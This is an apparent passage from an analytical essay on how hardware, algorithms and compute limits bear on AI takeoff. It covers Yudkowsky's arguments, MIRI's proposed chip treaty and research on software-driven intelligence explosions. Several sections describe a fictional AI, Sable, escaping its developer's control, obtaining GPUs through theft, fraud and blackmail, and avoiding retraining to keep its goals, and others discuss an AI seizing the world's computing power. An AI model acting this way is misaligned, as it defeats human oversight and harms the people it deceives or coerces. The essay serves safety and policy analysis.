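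Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method in the form of an imaginary dialogue. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) He had already held in 2013 that nobody could calculate a fixed hardware threshold, and now he explained why in more detail. The hardware needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it. In symbols, AGI becomes possible at the first time t when

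H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where H is the computing power available, K is what people know, and R is the computing power required by someone who knows that much. Forecasters can plot H, but they have no good measure of K and know almost nothing about R.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same mistake in 1988. He predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second, his estimate of a brain's computing power, by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew how to turn one into a mind. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's reasoning to expecting AGI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain runs on.

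He also described how knowledge reduces the computation needed to build an AI. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution to get a mind, using perhaps 10^43 operations. Gradient descent finds good programs with much less computation, and by his account had already cut that figure by about ten orders of magnitude. Later methods should bring it closer to the computation needed to run a single brain. Yudkowsky believed it could fall even further, and that a textbook from the future could explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

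Cotra's model assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the largest changes. If the same rate had held in the past, he said, researchers could match any AI result of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power. But the networks of 2006 stopped working when researchers made them too deep, and extra hardware couldn't fix that. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a $1 million contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computing power into much better answers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had changed this, and that the gains had no obvious limit so far.

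In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character objected that Yudkowsky couldn't both dismiss the calculation as irrelevant and say that it was bound to give too late a date. Yudkowsky granted "some justice to that". He thought people could learn very little from the calculation, and he believed for separate reasons that AGI would come sooner.

He also guessed that a GPT network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said that Cotra was right about scaling, but that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the forecast was too late, but he underestimated how far the existing approach would go with more hardware.

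A commenter under the dialogue went further, arguing that hardware had probably contributed more to AI progress than human research effort had, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few. This is a good reason to include computing power in forecasts, but we can't infer from it what would happen if AI suddenly multiplied the research effort too. That is the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms produce runaway progress on a fixed amount of hardware.

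Yudkowsky also still believed that Moore's Law would not keep its old pace once AIs were doing the research. He recalled raising this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2004. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research was what would keep the trend at that pace.

### Hardware in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) lists 43 numbered points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Most concern alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people want. Hardware comes up only occasionally.

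In point 1 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that AI is not limited to human ability or human learning speed. He cites AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. He adds that a smarter mind could learn more from the same evidence. In point 15, he argues that fast gains are likely and could break many safety measures at once. He bases this on human history, in which modern people lived for some 40,000 years before farming and then developed advanced technology in a burst. Neither argument involves the AI acquiring more computers.

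Point 2 is about gaining power without human infrastructure. Yudkowsky repeats his story of an AI that orders proteins by email and gets someone to mix them, but here the resulting molecular machines kill people, and he doesn't mention using them to build computers. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without "planet-sized supercomputers". DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could by then predict protein shapes very well on ordinary AI hardware. That is a fair reply to those critics, although designing a working molecular factory is much harder.

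"AGI Ruin" mentions an AI taking over computers for its own use only in point 3, where Yudkowsky lists examples of systems so dangerous that people must get alignment right on the first attempt. One is an AI that can "build something smarter than itself on the number of machines it can hack". Others include an AI that can build molecular machinery and one that can manipulate people. His argument doesn't depend on the hacked machines, because any of the other examples would support it. In his 2008 account, a similar takeover turned slow self-improvement into an explosion.

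"AGI Ruin" relies much more on people's access to hardware than on an AI's. In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" and algorithms keep improving. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, and later developers to need an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. In point 6, he says that someone would have to use an aligned AGI to stop all the other developers. He gives "burn all GPUs" as an example of how drastic the act would have to be, but says he doesn't recommend it.

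These points follow from his argument about falling hardware requirements. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that AGI needs, restricting chips alone only delays it. He wrote that restraint by the major developers would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. This condition is also relevant to MIRI's later proposals to cap computing power.

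## The 2025 book, proposed limits on computing power, and recent evidence

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. The book and its online supplement call for strict international limits on AI chips. Yudkowsky had argued for years that software matters more than hardware, so his support for these limits may seem odd.

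### Hardware in the book's story

The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, and its maker, Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics problems. Sable uses about 13,000 parallel streams of thought for the mathematics and the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks.

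The book gives Sable a "parallel scaling law", which means that it thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. AI in Context, in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's comparison with "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". Sable thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each GPU produces a hundred of them a second. Over sixteen hours, or 57,600 seconds, that makes

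100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that much.

The story assumes that the scaling law removes the slow knowledge sharing that makes extra copies of a mind less useful than one larger mind. AI in Context left the law out of a 40-minute video version of the story because the best current models have nothing like it, though they might within a few years. In the video, Sable instead consists of many separate copies.

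Sable later escapes Galvanic's control and gets 2,000 GPUs of its own through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time. Galvanic had given it a hundred times as many. Sable then tries to improve itself and fails, because more training might change its goals and it isn't yet smart enough to redesign itself by hand. It gets most of its later hardware from people who choose to run it. Companies install it on their own networks, and in a global medical emergency people devote every GPU in the world to a smaller version.

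Sable makes the jump to superintelligence three years after it first appears, when it understands its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself. It repeats this step before building molecular factories and new kinds of computers. Yudkowsky's earlier accounts also put new hardware last. But in 2008 he imagined that seizing other people's computers could set off an intelligence explosion, while the machines Sable steals mainly give it independence.

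Yudkowsky and Soares chose this slow pace deliberately. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page of the supplement, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They call it "entirely plausible" that this would have made superintelligence easy to reach. They present only the story's ending as a prediction, so the three-year delay is weak evidence of how fast they expect a takeoff to be.

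### Limits on chips and on research

The supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's technical governance team set out the same plan at greater length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward ASI, for decades if necessary.

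The plan measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

- The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of both.
- Anyone with chips worth more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

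The draft treaty adds a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues note that some 2025 models already exceed the first limit. DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The book suggests a stricter limit of eight chips. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, although *Article VI* of the draft treaty allows a complete production ban if supervision proves impossible.

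The chip limit is very tight by the standards of the time. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about two thousand years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of the supplement, explains why chips are a good target for regulation. Only a few firms can make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that the most advanced chip factories need. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and is visible by satellite. Yudkowsky and Soares think another country would need more than a decade to copy the supply chain.

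Algorithms are much harder to see, but the plan restricts research on them too. Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling about threefold each year. Second, some advances are sudden and large. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less computing power.

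The first reason alone would defeat a limit on chips within a decade. In one year, sixteen H100s at half speed can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, which is a two-thousandth of a run of 5 × 10^26. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms would close that gap in about seven years, since

3^7 ≈ 2,200

After that, a small unmonitored group could train the equivalent of 2025's largest model in one year. Article VIII of the draft treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods, training on consumer hardware or scattered machines, and AI methods other than machine learning. It also restricts work on better AI chips.

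This fits Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that the hardware AGI requires depends on what people know. A limit on chips restricts the available hardware, and a ban on research keeps new knowledge from reducing the amount needed. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever". They expect that people could learn enough by studying existing models to invent algorithms that evade the monitoring.

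The plan faces a harder problem if Yudkowsky is right about how far the computing requirement can fall. He believed that someone with enough knowledge could build AGI on a home computer from 1995. No chip limit could prevent that, so the plan would depend entirely on its research ban, which is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that the plan relies heavily on AI training continuing to need a lot of computing power. Newer models also give better results when they run for longer on a question, which limits on training don't prevent.

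They also admit that anyone who broke the rules could move quickly because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country starting again might need a decade or more.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because such an AI could make up for the limits on hardware by finding more efficient algorithms. They presented the plan again at a 2026 conference with the same thresholds and three reasons.

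### How far software could go on the same chips

Forethought examines the scenario that the plan is meant to prevent, in which AI can do all the work of AI research and nobody adds any chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling will be harder to achieve, but more researchers will be working on it. Progress speeds up if each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency.

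To estimate this, Forethought compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. The computing power needed to train language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (plausibly five to fourteen). The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought used a halving time of six months for both. It concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research workforce had grown, so the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI might then become dramatically more capable within months.

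One weakness is that the AI companies were also buying far more computers in those years. Some of the progress that Forethought credits to researchers may have come from the extra experiments this hardware allowed, and that source of progress would stop if hardware were fixed. Forethought acknowledges that fixed hardware limits experiments and that training each new model could take months, but it argues that better algorithms would make both faster. However, it also reports that among algorithms of all kinds, including those outside AI, nearly half had seen almost no improvement in efficiency over several decades.

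A lot therefore depends on whether more thinking can replace more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure this from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. If researchers and computers can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ:

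σ = (% change in computing per researcher) / (% change in wages relative to the price of computing)

If σ is above 1, extra thinking can largely substitute for extra computing. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing increasingly holds research back. At 0, extra thinking achieves nothing without more computing.

The first calculation counted computing power and gave σ = 2.58. The second was based on the assumption that experiments have to grow along with the leading models. It counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could afford and gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error easily includes 0. Depending on the calculation, the same records suggest that thinking replaces computing quite well or hardly at all.

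One reason to prefer the second calculation is that taking the size of the leading models into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first were right. But the data are poor, because the split between research and training at OpenAI in 2024 had to be used for every company and every year. Better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power, which could keep an explosion going even if σ is low. This wouldn't help if the models that researchers need to test grow just as fast, though an AI could choose to keep testing smaller ones.

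Both calculations also treat all researchers as equally good, so they only cover what happens when a company adds more people of the same ability. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about better minds. A smarter researcher might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by giving AI models eight research problems like those at leading AI companies. The models had to design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. A model counted as twice as good as a human expert if it reached the same score with half the computing power for its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

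They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on problems kept secret to prevent contamination. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. For this kind of work, each doubling is like having twice as many chips for experiments. Another year at the new rate would multiply efficiency by sixteen, but the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the multiple could be anywhere from about five to more than 130.

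This is the best evidence so far that better thinking can replace some computing power in AI research, but it covers only experiments on a problem that somebody else has chosen. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to propose research using only papers available in 2025, and compared over 90,000 proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. Experts also don't fully agree on which ideas are good. When Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's preferred answer 77% of the time.

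### Taking everyone else's chips

LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas are popular, has a reference page called *Intelligence explosion*. It says that an explosion would most typically come from an AI improving its own software, but could also come from "seizing all the computing power on the Internet". How much an AI could gain this way depends on how much of the world's hardware it already uses. If its share is s, then taking all the rest makes its hardware larger by a factor of

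1 / s

An AI that starts with 10% of the world's AI chips can grow at most tenfold, and one that starts with 1% can grow at most a hundredfold. An AI would have to start with 0.01% or less to achieve the 10,000-fold increase that Yudkowsky discussed in 2008.

The leading developers are probably well above that. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Anthropic has secured funding to lease more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, with about $35 billion of debt to buy them. That is only part of Anthropic's hardware, and it doesn't show what share of the world's chips Anthropic has. But electricity sets a rough upper limit on growth. Ten thousand times as much hardware of the same kind would need 10,000 gigawatts, while the world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If all data centres together used 3% of that electricity, they would draw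 about 100 gigawatts. An AI already running on one gigawatt could then grow perhaps a hundredfold by taking them all over, and less in practice, since many of their machines aren't AI chips.

Yudkowsky had guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI's work on itself ten times faster. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, a hundredfold gain would make it about three times faster:

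100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2

That could still matter to an AI close to sustained self-improvement, but it is much less than Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

A stolen copy on a small number of machines has more room to grow. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so one gigawatt could run roughly 800,000 of them, or four hundred times as many as Sable steals. But much of that growth would only bring the copy back up to the computing power its developer already had.

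### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has a background in deep learning and GPU programming, thinks there is little room for an AI to improve itself without more hardware. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) disputes Yudkowsky's belief that the brain is a badly designed computer. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires at its temperature. Cannell replies that this treats a connection between neurons as a simple on-off switch, when it does something closer to multiplication, which takes far more energy. Moving signals around the brain takes energy too. He concludes that the brain is close to the best that any conventional computer could do, and that chipmakers are approaching the same limits.

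He makes a similar argument about software. He thinks the basic method of intelligence is fairly simple, that evolution and AI researchers both found it, and that results depend mostly on how much computing power goes into training. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in thirty years. He predicts that AGI will need about as much training as GPT-4, and that superintelligence will need far more. If he is right, an AI will find little to improve in its own code.

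The evidence since then has so far counted against the claim about software. In *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same eight-month halving of training requirements that Forethought uses. They also point out that a person runs on about 100 watts, which proves that general intelligence can run on far less power than current AI uses. Cannell could accept this and still say that the improvement will stop near the level of the brain. But his figures raise a problem for MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations. The limit falls in the middle of his range for a human lifetime of learning, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could stay under it.

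Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that an AI doesn't need to be efficient, because it could build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter said that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet plane, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Cannell conceded that energy would not be a tight constraint on early AGI, though he expected it to become a larger part of the cost.

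Who is right depends on how much thinking a takeover requires. In his follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell says that the "foom" he disputes is a jump from the ability of one person to that of human civilization within days or hours. Suppose that matching one person takes ten GPUs and ten kilowatts. Ten billion such minds would need 100 terawatts, nearly thirty times the world's electricity output, so a jump that large would require much better hardware or software. But at the same rate, one gigawatt would run 100,000 minds. The supplement estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve the leading AI algorithms, so even an AI no more efficient than Cannell allows could run many times that number of human-level minds. It would also need some of its chips for experiments, which would leave fewer for thinking.
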